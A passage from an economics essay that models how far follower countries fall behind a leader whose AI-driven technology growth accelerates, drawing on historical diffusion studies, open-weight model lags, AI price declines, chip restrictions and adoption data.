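Doubling μ to 0.1 would only slightly delay the fall in a. The follower would reach each value of a with half as many years left before T, so a would fall to 0.04 six months before T instead of a year before.

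The follower falls further behind under the other two laws, because its technology is still finite at T. With a 20-year lag, its technology at T is what the leader had 20 years earlier. Under the logistic law with c = 0.05, a follower that does not innovate itself always grows by less than 5% a year, so its technology rises less than 2.7-fold in the 20 years before T, while the leader's becomes infinite.

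For a to stay constant, diffusion would have to speed up along with the leader. μ would have to rise in proportion to 1/(T − t), and a lag would have to shrink in proportion to the time left, T − t. For a follower to keep a quarter of the leader's technology when k is 2, the lag can never be longer than the time left. It could be ten years when ten years are left, but would have to fall to one month by the time one month is left.

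A realistic value of k is hard to choose. If technology grows according to

dA/dt = c A^(1+ε)

with c now just a constant, then k is 1/ε and the ratio of growth rates tends to 1 − ε. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use an ε of 0.39 for AI software, based on another group's central estimates. The follower's growth would then approach 61% of the leader's. They present the value as an illustration, and it applies to AI software that does all of its own research, not to a whole economy.

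The main disagreement is over whether diffusion speeds up by itself. In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that leaks, spying and ordinary diffusion happen at a human pace, so a country far enough into an intelligence explosion will outpace them. This corresponds to a fixed μ. But if followers had equally capable AI systems, those systems could read papers, take products apart and redesign factories much faster than people can, and μ would rise with g, perhaps nearly in proportion. Forethought expects a lot of diffusion for a different reason. It expects American AI systems to direct production in factories all over the world, because that is where the workers and machines are, so new physical technologies would often be made abroad first. In the model, some ideas would then arrive with no lag.

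A follower trying to speed up in time would also have trouble knowing how much time is left. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random, and the typical percentage error in predicting the remaining time doesn't shrink as the end approaches. Even for an observer who knows every parameter, it is no smaller a month before the end than a year before.

### Why technology never becomes infinite

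The results at T itself are not predictions. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers whose estimates they use treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down. Li and colleagues also recall that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve with k = 1 to two thousand years of population figures and found that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has since passed with the population still finite.

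*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that technology can become infinite by a given date only if improvements compound infinitely many times before then. This requires either continuous improvement or rounds of improvement that shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, so technology remains finite as long as the improvement in each round is finite.

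This is a weakness of models where better AI immediately speeds up research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, any software explosion that raises the growth rate at a sustained pace also makes technology infinite in finite time. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between improving an AI system and using the improved system for research. Technology then stays finite at every date, however short the delay.

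The delayed model removes the infinity, but a follower whose speed is fixed still falls further behind. With the same estimates, the logarithm of the leader's technology and the technology's growth rate, g, both eventually grow by a factor of about 1.39 with each delay period. Under proportional catch-up, a is roughly μ/g once g is much larger than μ, so if the delay is a year, a falls by about 28% a year for as long as this continues.

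The same approximation applies to slower acceleration. If the leader's growth rate doubles every ten years, a roughly halves every ten years, so the follower grows about seven percentage points a year more slowly than the leader. That difference stays about the same while both growth rates rise, so the two rates get closer in proportion even as the technology gap widens. Under this law, acceleration drives the countries apart. If the leader grows steadily at 50% a year, a stays at a low constant, but if the leader's growth rate keeps rising without limit, even slowly, a falls toward zero.

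### If the acceleration ends

Any real acceleration presumably stops eventually. If the leader's growth then levels off at a higher rate, the follower returns to the leader's growth rate under both proportional catch-up and a fixed lag, but with the lower a that the formulas give for that rate. Under the logistic law, this happens only if c + h exceeds the new rate.

If the leader's growth returns to its original rate, the follower's loss of position is temporary under all three laws, but the recovery times are very different. Suppose the leader grows at 20% for ten years and then returns to 2%, with the same speeds as in the earlier tables. Under proportional catch-up, the follower is growing at 15.6% when the leader slows down, and it regains half the lost ground in about ten years. With a 20-year lag, the follower regains nothing for another decade. It then goes through the same ten-year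 boom the leader had, and it regains half the lost ground 17 years after the leader's boom ended. Under the logistic law, the follower's growth stays below 5%, less than three points above the leader's, and it takes about 61 years to regain half the lost ground.

Stokey's model is a version of logistic catch-up in which the speed depends on the country's skills relative to the frontier, and technology decays if the country doesn't maintain it. A country that starts close enough to the frontier keeps pace with it, but one with the same policies that starts too far behind stagnates at a minimal level of technology that doesn't depend on the frontier. A long enough boom in the leading country could cause a follower that had been keeping pace to stagnate, because its technology and skills would both fall relative to the frontier. Its growth rate would then stay below the leader's even after the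 leader slowed down, unless it lowered its barriers or built up its skills enough to start catching up again.

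## How fast ideas have spread so far

The growth rate of the technological frontier has risen roughly tenfold once in history. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) simulates the last two centuries with frontier technology raising incomes by 0.2% a year before 1765, when James Watt developed his steam engine, and by 2% a year afterwards.

Suppose a follower always trails the leader by 100 years. For a century after Watt, the follower keeps growing at 0.2% while the leader grows at 2%, and the leader's income climbs from 1.2 times the follower's to 7.4 times. Then the follower's growth also jumps to 2%, and the ratio stops rising. With a lag like this, a century of very unequal growth is a transition from a small gap in income levels to a large one. The 100-year lag is only an example. The actual ratio between average incomes in Western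 and non-Western countries rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000.

The evidence against a shared growth rate would be stronger if the ratio kept rising long after the leader's technologies had time to arrive, or if some countries kept growing more slowly than the leader however far behind they fell.

### Growth rates since 1870

Most poor countries have no income figures for 1870, so *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997) works backwards from later ones. Nobody has recorded a population living for long on less than about $250 per person a year (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for local prices), and at lower incomes, people would have been too unhealthy for the population to grow. US income per person more than quadrupled between 1870 and 1960. Any country with an income below $1,000 per person in 1960 must therefore have grown more slowly than the United States, and this was true of 42 of the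 125 countries with data.

Assuming income per person in the poorest country was $250 in 1870, the richest country's was 8.7 times as high that year, 38.5 times in 1960 and 45.2 times in 1990. The ratio between the average rich country and the average of all the others rose less, from 2.4 in 1870 to 4.5 in 1990, which means the rich countries grew about half a percentage point a year faster. At that pace, the two groups would have had equal incomes around 1700, so a growth difference this large can't have begun much earlier. The difference could end, but data up to 1990 showed no sign of that.

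From 1870 to 1960, 17 countries that are rich today grew at similar rates. They averaged 1.54% a year, and only Australia was more than half a percentage point from that average. But Pritchett points out that choosing countries because they are rich today almost guarantees this result, because it leaves out countries like Argentina, which was relatively rich and fell behind.

In later data, poorer countries begin to catch up with richer ones. *Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) compares countries' growth over ten-year periods with their incomes at the start of each period. Incomes diverged at a rate of 0.5% a year from 1985 to 1995, but converged at 0.7% a year from 2005 to 2015. At that rate of convergence, a country with a quarter of another's income grows about one percentage point a year faster, and takes about a century to reach half of the other's income.

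Part of the change came from slower growth at the frontier. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and has grown slowest since, while growth in the other three quarters accelerated through the 1990s and early 2000s. Under proportional catch-up, the leaders' slowdown alone would produce some convergence, because slower frontier growth raises the followers' long-run level relative to the leaders.

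Kremer and colleagues accept that the convergence may be temporary, perhaps a result of high commodity prices, though it remains when they leave out resource-rich countries. Other economists who measure from a fixed starting date of 1960 find no convergence. *Growing Pains?*, a published comment on the paper, adds that inequality within countries was rising at the same time, so the convergence is less good for the world's poor than national averages suggest.

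Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, dispute that convergence has changed. If every country has its own long-run level of relative income and has reached it, poor and rich countries grow equally fast. Comparing growth with income then shows no convergence, even if each country would quickly return to its own level after a shock. Acemoglu and Molina therefore use country fixed effects to estimate a separate level for each country. They find that about 88% of countries tend to return to their own level, and that the average speed has hardly changed over the decades. Kremer and colleagues reply that these fixed effects absorb the differences that a study of convergence should explain. If the fixed effects are allowed to vary by decade, the fixed effects themselves have been converging since the 1990s.

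The dispute is mostly about whether level gaps are shrinking or staying put. Either would be compatible with a shared growth rate.

### How slowly countries move toward a common path

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, use the longest dataset, which covers 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They model the logarithm of each country's income as a common trend plus a deviation that eventually fades. The trend follows the average of the developed economies and grows at about 1.9% a year. Because they assume a shared long-run growth rate, their results can't test whether there is one, only show how long it would take to become visible.

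Deviations fade very slowly, with half-lives of 78 to 502 years across most of the estimates. Over the 118 years of data, a country would lose about 65% of its deviation at the shortest of these half-lives and about 15% at the longest. A 15% loss would be hard to tell apart from a gap that never closes.

In one check that does bear on the assumption, they estimated the model with data up to 1977 only and forecast the following decades. About half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range, twice as many as expected. The model had overestimated how well countries would keep up with the common trend. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well, so the period of poor forecasts roughly coincides with the divergence that Kremer and colleagues found.

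When Müller and colleagues drop the common trend and forecast each country from its own history alone, the model extrapolates South Korea's rapid growth, and South Korea ends up more than six times as rich as the United States in a century. They consider this unreasonable, with good reason. A forecast based only on a country's own past can't account for its growth slowing as it nears the frontier.

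Some countries may have been outside the common pattern. Benhabib and Spiegel used their estimates of logistic catch-up to identify 27 countries that had too little schooling in 1960 to match the leader's productivity growth. Over the next 35 years, 22 of them grew more slowly than the leader. This would count against a universal shared rate. But in their model a country can later raise its schooling past the threshold needed to match the leader's growth, and 35 years of slow growth may be temporary.

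### When technologies arrive and how much countries use them

Income is an indirect measure of diffusion because wars, savings and commodity prices affect it too. Several economists have instead tracked individual technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies faster.

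Comin and Mestieri extended this to 25 technologies, from mechanical spindles to the internet, in 139 countries. They also separated the date when a technology arrives from how much a country then uses it. Curves of telephone lines relative to GDP have nearly the same shape in different countries. They are further to the right where telephones arrived later, and lower where a country uses fewer telephones for its level of income, even long after they arrived. Because use rises steeply at first and then levels off, the bend in the curve shows roughly when a country started using a technology, even if nobody kept records in the first years.

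The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption is 42 years, but it is 130 years for spindles, 49 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Intensity of use averages 47% of the Western level, or about 36% excluding Western countries.

Comin and Mestieri's main finding is that lags and intensity have moved in opposite directions. Their estimated trends imply these typical values for technologies invented at three dates:

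| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag in other countries | Difference | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1975 | 11 years | 15 years | 4 years | 25% |

New technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but poor countries use them much less. In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, the trends in arrival time and use together account for three quarters of the increase in the ratio of Western to non-Western incomes since 1820. Slow arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low use explains the divergence in the twentieth.

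An adoption lag that stays finite produces a gap in technology levels but not in long-run growth rates. But if poor countries used each year's new technologies 0.5% less intensively than the previous year's, forever, their relative technology level would fall toward zero, even if every technology arrived on the day it was invented. Of the diffusion findings here, the decline in intensity of use points most directly to diverging growth rates.

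This finding is not very firm, however. The year of invention explains only 11% of the variation in intensity outside the West. Comin and Mestieri prefer a steady decline because it fits the data better than a single drop around 1860, which would be a level effect, but the difference in fit is slight. They don't try to explain why intensity differs. It could reflect anything from missing roads to expensive credit, so low intensity doesn't necessarily mean that people in a country lack the idea.

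Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeat the exercise with 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization. They add wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks. The average lag is almost the same, at 41 years. The lag is only seven years for 3G networks and two for 4G, but 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

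The long lags reflect the choice of starting dates more than the speed of diffusion. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a silicon cell made at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, but for decades afterward few people anywhere had a good reason to buy either. Lags counted from invention therefore overstate how far followers are behind the leader, so the difference between the two groups of countries is more useful here than the average for all of them.

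Like Comin and Mestieri, Fink and colleagues find a decline in intensity for technologies invented before 1990, though at 0.29% a year instead of 0.5%. The trend reverses for technologies invented after 1990, and the average country's intensity for 4G is 135% of the level in advanced economies. But the post-1990 group consists only of 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. For cellphones and the internet, where the data are closer to actual use, intensity is only about 43% and 44% of the advanced-economy level, so use has apparently not spread as evenly as network coverage.

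Both studies probably make diffusion look faster than it is. They include only technologies with data for many rich and poor countries, so a technology that never left the rich countries wouldn't appear. They also discard implausible or imprecise estimates, which leaves 65% of the country-technology pairs in Comin and Mestieri's data and 57% in Fink and colleagues'.

### How much growth comes from foreign research

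*International Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum 1999) uses patents to infer whose research a country's growth depends on, which counts of telephones don't show. A foreign patent costs money, so an inventor applies for one only in countries where the invention is likely to be used and where protection is worth the price. The pattern of applications is therefore evidence of where ideas go.

In "International Technology Diffusion: Theory and Measurement" (1999), Eaton and Kortum fitted a model of how ideas spread between countries to data from the five leading research economies. They found that research done abroad was about two-thirds as potent as research at home, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of the growth in every country in the sample. In France, foreign research accounted for 87% of productivity growth.

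This estimate comes closest to measuring the spillover share, ψ, but it has two limits. First, all five countries were rich and did a lot of research themselves, which presumably made it easier for them to use other countries' research, so research done in the United States may not be two-thirds as potent in Mali. Second, Eaton and Kortum's model gives all countries the same long-run growth rate by construction. The speed at which a country adopts ideas determines only its productivity rank, so the estimate can't be evidence for a shared growth rate.

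An earlier version of this work, *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (Eaton and Kortum, 1994), finds that about half of US productivity growth came from foreign technology, yet American inventors earned 98% of their invention revenue at home. In the models of automated research, income pays for research machines, so it matters that ideas can spread abroad without bringing their inventors much foreign income.

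### What these speeds imply for a faster leader

The diffusion formulas turn these estimates into relative technology levels at higher growth rates. Applying them to Comin and Mestieri's lags only requires treating the difference between the two groups of countries as a fixed lag.

The "two-thirds as potent" estimate is ambiguous. A third of foreign ideas may never be usable, in which case the follower's level is two thirds of the frontier's at any growth rate. The estimate could also reflect delay. If the frontier was growing at 2% a year when Eaton and Kortum made the estimate, a fixed lag of 20 years would produce the same two thirds, and so would proportional catch-up with a μ of 0.04.

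*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, provides a third estimate. It finds that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Under proportional catch-up, this 4% corresponds to μ + g, the rate at which a follower approaches its long-run relative level, so μ would be only 2% if the frontier grows at 2%. Under the logistic law, the corresponding rate is c − (g − h), so with the same frontier growth c would be 6% if the follower does not innovate.

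| Estimate | Interpretation | Level if the leader grows at 2% | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Mestieri, technologies from 1900 | Fixed lag of 14 years | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Comin and Mestieri, technologies from 1975 | Fixed lag of 4 years | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Eaton and Kortum | A third of ideas never usable | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Eaton and Kortum | Proportional catch-up, μ = 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
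| Eaton and Kortum | Fixed lag of 20 years | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Comin and colleagues | Proportional catch-up, μ = 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Comin and colleagues | Logistic catch-up, c = 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.17 | no steady level |

At 2% growth, all seven rows put the follower's technology between one half and nine tenths of the leader's. At 20%, that share could be two thirds or a fiftieth, or it could keep falling forever. The three rows for Eaton and Kortum are the most worrying because they rest on a single measurement and differ only in the assumptions about what lies behind it.

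These figures exclude low intensity of use, which would reduce them further. At 2% growth, an intensity of 36% lowers a follower's technology level far more than a four-year lag does. At 20% growth, the four-year lag alone leaves the follower with less than half of the leader's technology level.

Small errors in measuring lags also matter more when the leader grows quickly. For technologies invented in 1975, Fink and colleagues' trends imply that developing countries were only about four months behind advanced ones, rather than four years. If the leader grows at 2% a year, this difference matters little, since the follower's level is 0.99 of the leader's with the shorter lag and 0.92 with the longer one. At 20%, the levels are 0.93 and 0.45. Neither trend can safely be extended much further. Fink and colleagues' lines cross around 1980, which would mean that poor countries now adopt new technologies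 before rich ones. Their estimates for technologies invented after 1990 suggest that rich countries' lags are falling faster again, but these estimates use only 12 observations from advanced economies.

The historical record contains almost no evidence on whether lags shrink when the frontier speeds up, as Nelson and Phelps thought they should. Lags have fallen a great deal since the nineteenth century, but growth at the frontier has stayed close to 2% for most of that time, so something else must have shortened them, perhaps the telegraph, cheaper shipping or better schools. Those improvements could continue, but they aren't evidence of how firms in a follower country would respond to a frontier that moves ten times as fast.

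The best available evidence on speed may be the fastest growth that follower countries have achieved. In Pritchett's data, South Korea grew 6.9% a year from 1960 to 1992 and Taiwan grew about 6.3%. Only 11 of 108 developing countries exceeded 4.2% a year between 1960 and 1990. Matching a leader that grows at 5% would therefore require growth close to that of the most successful tenth, and there is no precedent for matching one that grows at 20%. However, these countries were following a much slower leader. Under proportional catch-up, they would have grown faster behind a faster leader, whereas under the logistic law, Korea may already have been near its limit.

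## What makes AI-made ideas spread or stay at home

Suppose an AI system at an American company designs a better battery. A manufacturer in another country could read a paper about the design, buy the batteries, or use a similar AI system to design its own. A government or company can block any one of these without blocking the others.

### Findings, products and AI systems

Copying a published finding costs almost nothing, but using it takes engineers who understand it, suitable equipment and often know-how that the paper leaves out. The leader's decision to publish affects ψ, the share of its ideas that the follower can use at all, and waiting to publish lengthens the lag, τ. The speed at which the follower then puts findings into practice, μ or c in the catch-up models, depends on its skills and equipment.

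A product lets people use an idea without understanding it. A bus company needs money and charging stations, but not chemists, to benefit from the new battery. Imported products therefore raise ψ in production, and any delay before they go on sale in the follower country adds to τ. The products help the follower's researchers less, because they would have to take the battery apart to learn how it works.

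An AI system that makes ideas can do some of the follower's own research, including work on problems nobody in the leading country cares about. It can also help the follower copy, by reading foreign papers and working out the missing steps, which raises μ and c. The follower needs computing power, electricity and people who can test the results for this.

There is much more data on how AI systems spread than on how their discoveries spread, so most of the evidence below is indirect.

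### How far behind open-weight models are

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Once somebody has downloaded a copy, the developer can't take it back. Open weights are therefore the most secure way for a follower to get an AI system, and the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models is a rough estimate of τ for such systems.

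Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a common index:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model in early December 2026. By then it was 93 days behind, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The average lag is therefore longer than the lag at release. If a new best open model came out every six months, each 64 days behind at release, open models would be about five months behind on average.

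Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, but six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026 and about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability.

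The measured lag of open models also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to what models can do on new problems.

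None of these figures is precise. Epoch AI found that open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, in early 2026. The uncertainty range for a single model can be wider than this 8-point gap. For Kimi K2.6, it runs from about 148 to 159 points.

The time by which open models trail the frontier has not clearly shrunk as the frontier has sped up. In Raschka's list, the two releases from 2024 and early 2025 were about 100 days behind on average, and the three from 2026 were about 111 days behind. METR estimated that one leading company's rate of progress doubled over roughly the same period. If lags shortened automatically when the frontier moved faster, as Nelson and Phelps expected, open models should now trail by fewer days. The data look more like a fixed lag, but five releases are far too few to be sure.

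A short lag on a benchmark also matters little if people can't do much with the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that no one used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas more recent open models can do many of the same coding tasks as the closed models that companies pay for. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will spread in repetitive automation, but says closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. That would give the leader a source of improvement that followers couldn't download.

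### Distillation

To distill a model, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. A follower needs only access to the stronger model's outputs, so a product that provides this access can also be used to build other AI systems. Distillation shortens τ and lowers the cost of copying.

Distillation copies what a model can do but reveals much less about how its developers trained it, and a follower has to repeat the process with each new generation. Distillation alone can keep a follower a short distance behind the best released model, but the follower can't distill models that stay inside a laboratory because it can't query them.

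Sources disagree about how much of the short lag comes from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes a US official who says Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If Washington is right, American companies could lengthen the lag considerably by detecting and blocking distillation, but this would have less effect if Chinese developers owe more to their own research.

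### Falling prices turn an income gap into a delay

A follower also has to afford the AI systems it can get. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

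At that rate, a poorer country gets the same capability after a wait. Suppose it can pay only a quarter as much for a task, in line with the 4 to 1 income ratio from the start. It has to wait until the price has fallen to a quarter, which takes

ln 4 / ln 13 = 0.54 years

or about six and a half months. A country that can pay only a hundredth as much waits about 22 months. If the leader's income grew five percentage points a year faster than the follower's, the wait would lengthen by only about a week each year.

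Prices may be falling more slowly than this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* puts the decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and at the lower rate the country with a quarter of the income waits about ten months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for two mathematics benchmarks that differ even more, at about 24-fold a year for one and threefold for the other. Roodman and Bye also find that prices fall fastest just after a capability appears, and that after two years the decline slows to about fivefold a year. This lengthens the wait for the poorest countries, which depend on the later price cuts.

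One reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article points out that useful work also requires retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expects the total cost to fall much more slowly than the benchmark price. Another notes that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the price decline.

All these figures describe the price of a fixed capability. The newest systems, which are the most likely to make new discoveries, remain expensive to develop and run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Falling prices therefore help a follower use last year's AI much more than they help it compete with the newest systems.

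### What stays inside the laboratory

The measured lags start when a company makes a closed model publicly available, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose a company uses a new model for its own research for six months before selling access, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that. For research, the lag is then nine months. If the leader's technology grows at 20% a year, a follower nine months behind has 86% of the leader's level, compared with 95% for one three months behind.

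Some AI systems may never go on sale. For example, Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased in May 2026. Google DeepMind could still publish the mathematics the system produces, and those findings would then spread without the system being released.

How far an idea spreads depends partly on whether a company can profit from it without revealing it. A battery maker has to sell its batteries to profit from a new design, and competitors can then take one apart. A company with a better method for training AI models can keep the method secret and sell only access to the resulting model. For example, Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment removed evidence that could help other developers. In the two-country model, ψ for AI research may therefore be low even if ψ for most other fields is high. AI research, which speeds up all the other fields, would then be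 one of the closed fields in the earlier example, whose ideas never cross borders.

### Restrictions on access

A company that rents a model over the internet can also stop renting it to a particular country. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, don't offer their models in mainland China. Open weights protect a follower only partly against a cutoff. The models it has already downloaded keep working. But if it could get nothing newer and made no progress of its own, a leader growing at 20% a year would be 2.7 times further ahead after five years. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) advises developing countries to make their national systems work with several providers, so that they don't depend too much on any one.

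Limits on chips work more slowly, because they reduce a country's ability to build and run its own systems. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese developers had used such data centers abroad to access Nvidia chips without importing them.

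Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). In the calculation above, doubling the interval from six months to a year raises the average lag from about five months to eight, even if each new model is still 64 days behind at release. This is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because other developers would fill part of the gap and Moonshot's estimate comes from unnamed sources.

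The rule is aimed at China, but it could slow diffusion elsewhere too. A company in Kenya or Brazil can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as a company in Shanghai. The best American alternative, Amazon Ergo, was about three months further behind in early December. If Chinese developers stopped publishing competitive models, everyone who relies on open weights would fall back by about three months.

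China's own chips don't yet make up for the restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Countries that face no restrictions also compete for chips, because demand still exceeds supply.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the most regular figures on AI use by country. They give the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, which Microsoft averages for a richer group of economies, the Global North, and a poorer one, the Global South. The table combines Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and the latest figures, from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026):

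| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use as widening. It has widened in percentage points, but the ratio has barely changed, so by the definitions used here it looks like a level gap rather than a divergence in growth rates. The comparison with technology levels is loose because the share of people who use AI can't rise above 100%.

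The gap is also large when measured in years. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's early 2025 level in late 2028, about three and a half years later. This projection is rough because the earlier figures cover half-years and the later ones cover quarters, and a shorter period captures fewer occasional users.

A country can use AI widely without making it. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power but ranks 21st in use, at 33%, while Singapore is at 64.3%. Language also seems to matter. Microsoft partly credits better performance in Asian languages for faster adoption in Asia, where South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains in the first quarter of 2026.

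The figures come from Microsoft's anonymized user data. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the company adjusts them for differences in operating systems, devices, internet access and population. These adjustments matter most where few people use Microsoft's software and many go online only by phone, so the estimates are probably least reliable for the poorest countries. They also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day.

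Surveys of companies come closer to measuring production. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States. The US share is almost 1.9 times India's, which is close to Microsoft's ratio for individuals. But the survey leaves out India's many informal businesses, which presumably use less AI, and "some form of AI" can include very light use. The Bank adds that the gap is wider for advanced applications.

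Depending on what one measures, then, followers are anywhere from a few months to several years behind. Under a fixed lag, the difference is enormous when the frontier moves quickly. The table shows what a follower's relative technology level would be if all its technology trailed by the same amount:

| Lag | Where it comes from | Leader grows at 20% | At 50% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Best open-weight model in December 2026 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
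| 9 months | Open models on private benchmarks | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 3.5 years | AI use in the Global South | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

### From chatbots to new production methods

Counts of AI users don't distinguish a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to write a letter from a manufacturer that redesigns its production line with AI. The shopkeeper has only adopted a convenient product, while the manufacturer has changed how it makes things, which usually takes new equipment, reorganized work and retrained staff. Fink and colleagues' mobile network data had the same weakness because they counted everyone within range of a signal.

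The World Bank's evidence suggests that many firms in poorer countries are closer to the shopkeeper. World Bank staff describe AI use in South Asia as relatively basic. They say that reliable infrastructure, organized data, skills and management are now harder to get than the technology itself, and that without them access to AI will spread faster than meaningful adoption.

Current AI may also be less useful in poor economies. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. Workers in poorer countries are therefore less likely to be replaced, but fewer of their tasks could be done more cheaply by a chatbot, so the same model would probably raise output by less.

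Even in rich countries, companies that rely on AI models still need skilled people to check the output, and such people are scarcer in most follower countries. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

If a factory started making an AI-designed battery without using AI itself, neither Microsoft's data nor the firm surveys would count that as AI adoption. A follower could therefore rank low in AI adoption and still benefit from AI-made ideas by importing products and copying designs.

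### Whether AI makes ideas easier to absorb

The optimistic case is that AI supplies the skills whose absence has held follower countries back. A model can explain a foreign paper in the local language and answer a technician's questions at any hour. The World Bank calls such cheap, specialized tools "small AI", and they can work through text messages and basic phones. It says AI is already speeding up medical screening and improving farmers' weather forecasts. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, argues that developing countries need neither large models nor big data centers to benefit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

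The Bank's most ambitious claim is that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. A follower would need the same tenfold speed-up to keep its relative level if the leader's growth rose from 2% to 20%. But the Bank's claim depends on governments quickly closing the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions, and no one has yet observed such a speed-up.

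Security research gives a more direct example of AI turning published information into working knowledge. The code that repairs a flaw in a program gives clues about the flaw, but working out how to exploit it takes skill. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A skilled person could presumably have done this too, but anyone can now download the model that does it.

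Everything in that example happened on computers. Afrigen, the South African vaccine company, had to find the right mixing conditions by experiment. An AI system might have suggested better experiments, but the company would still have needed the laboratory, the materials and the time to run them.

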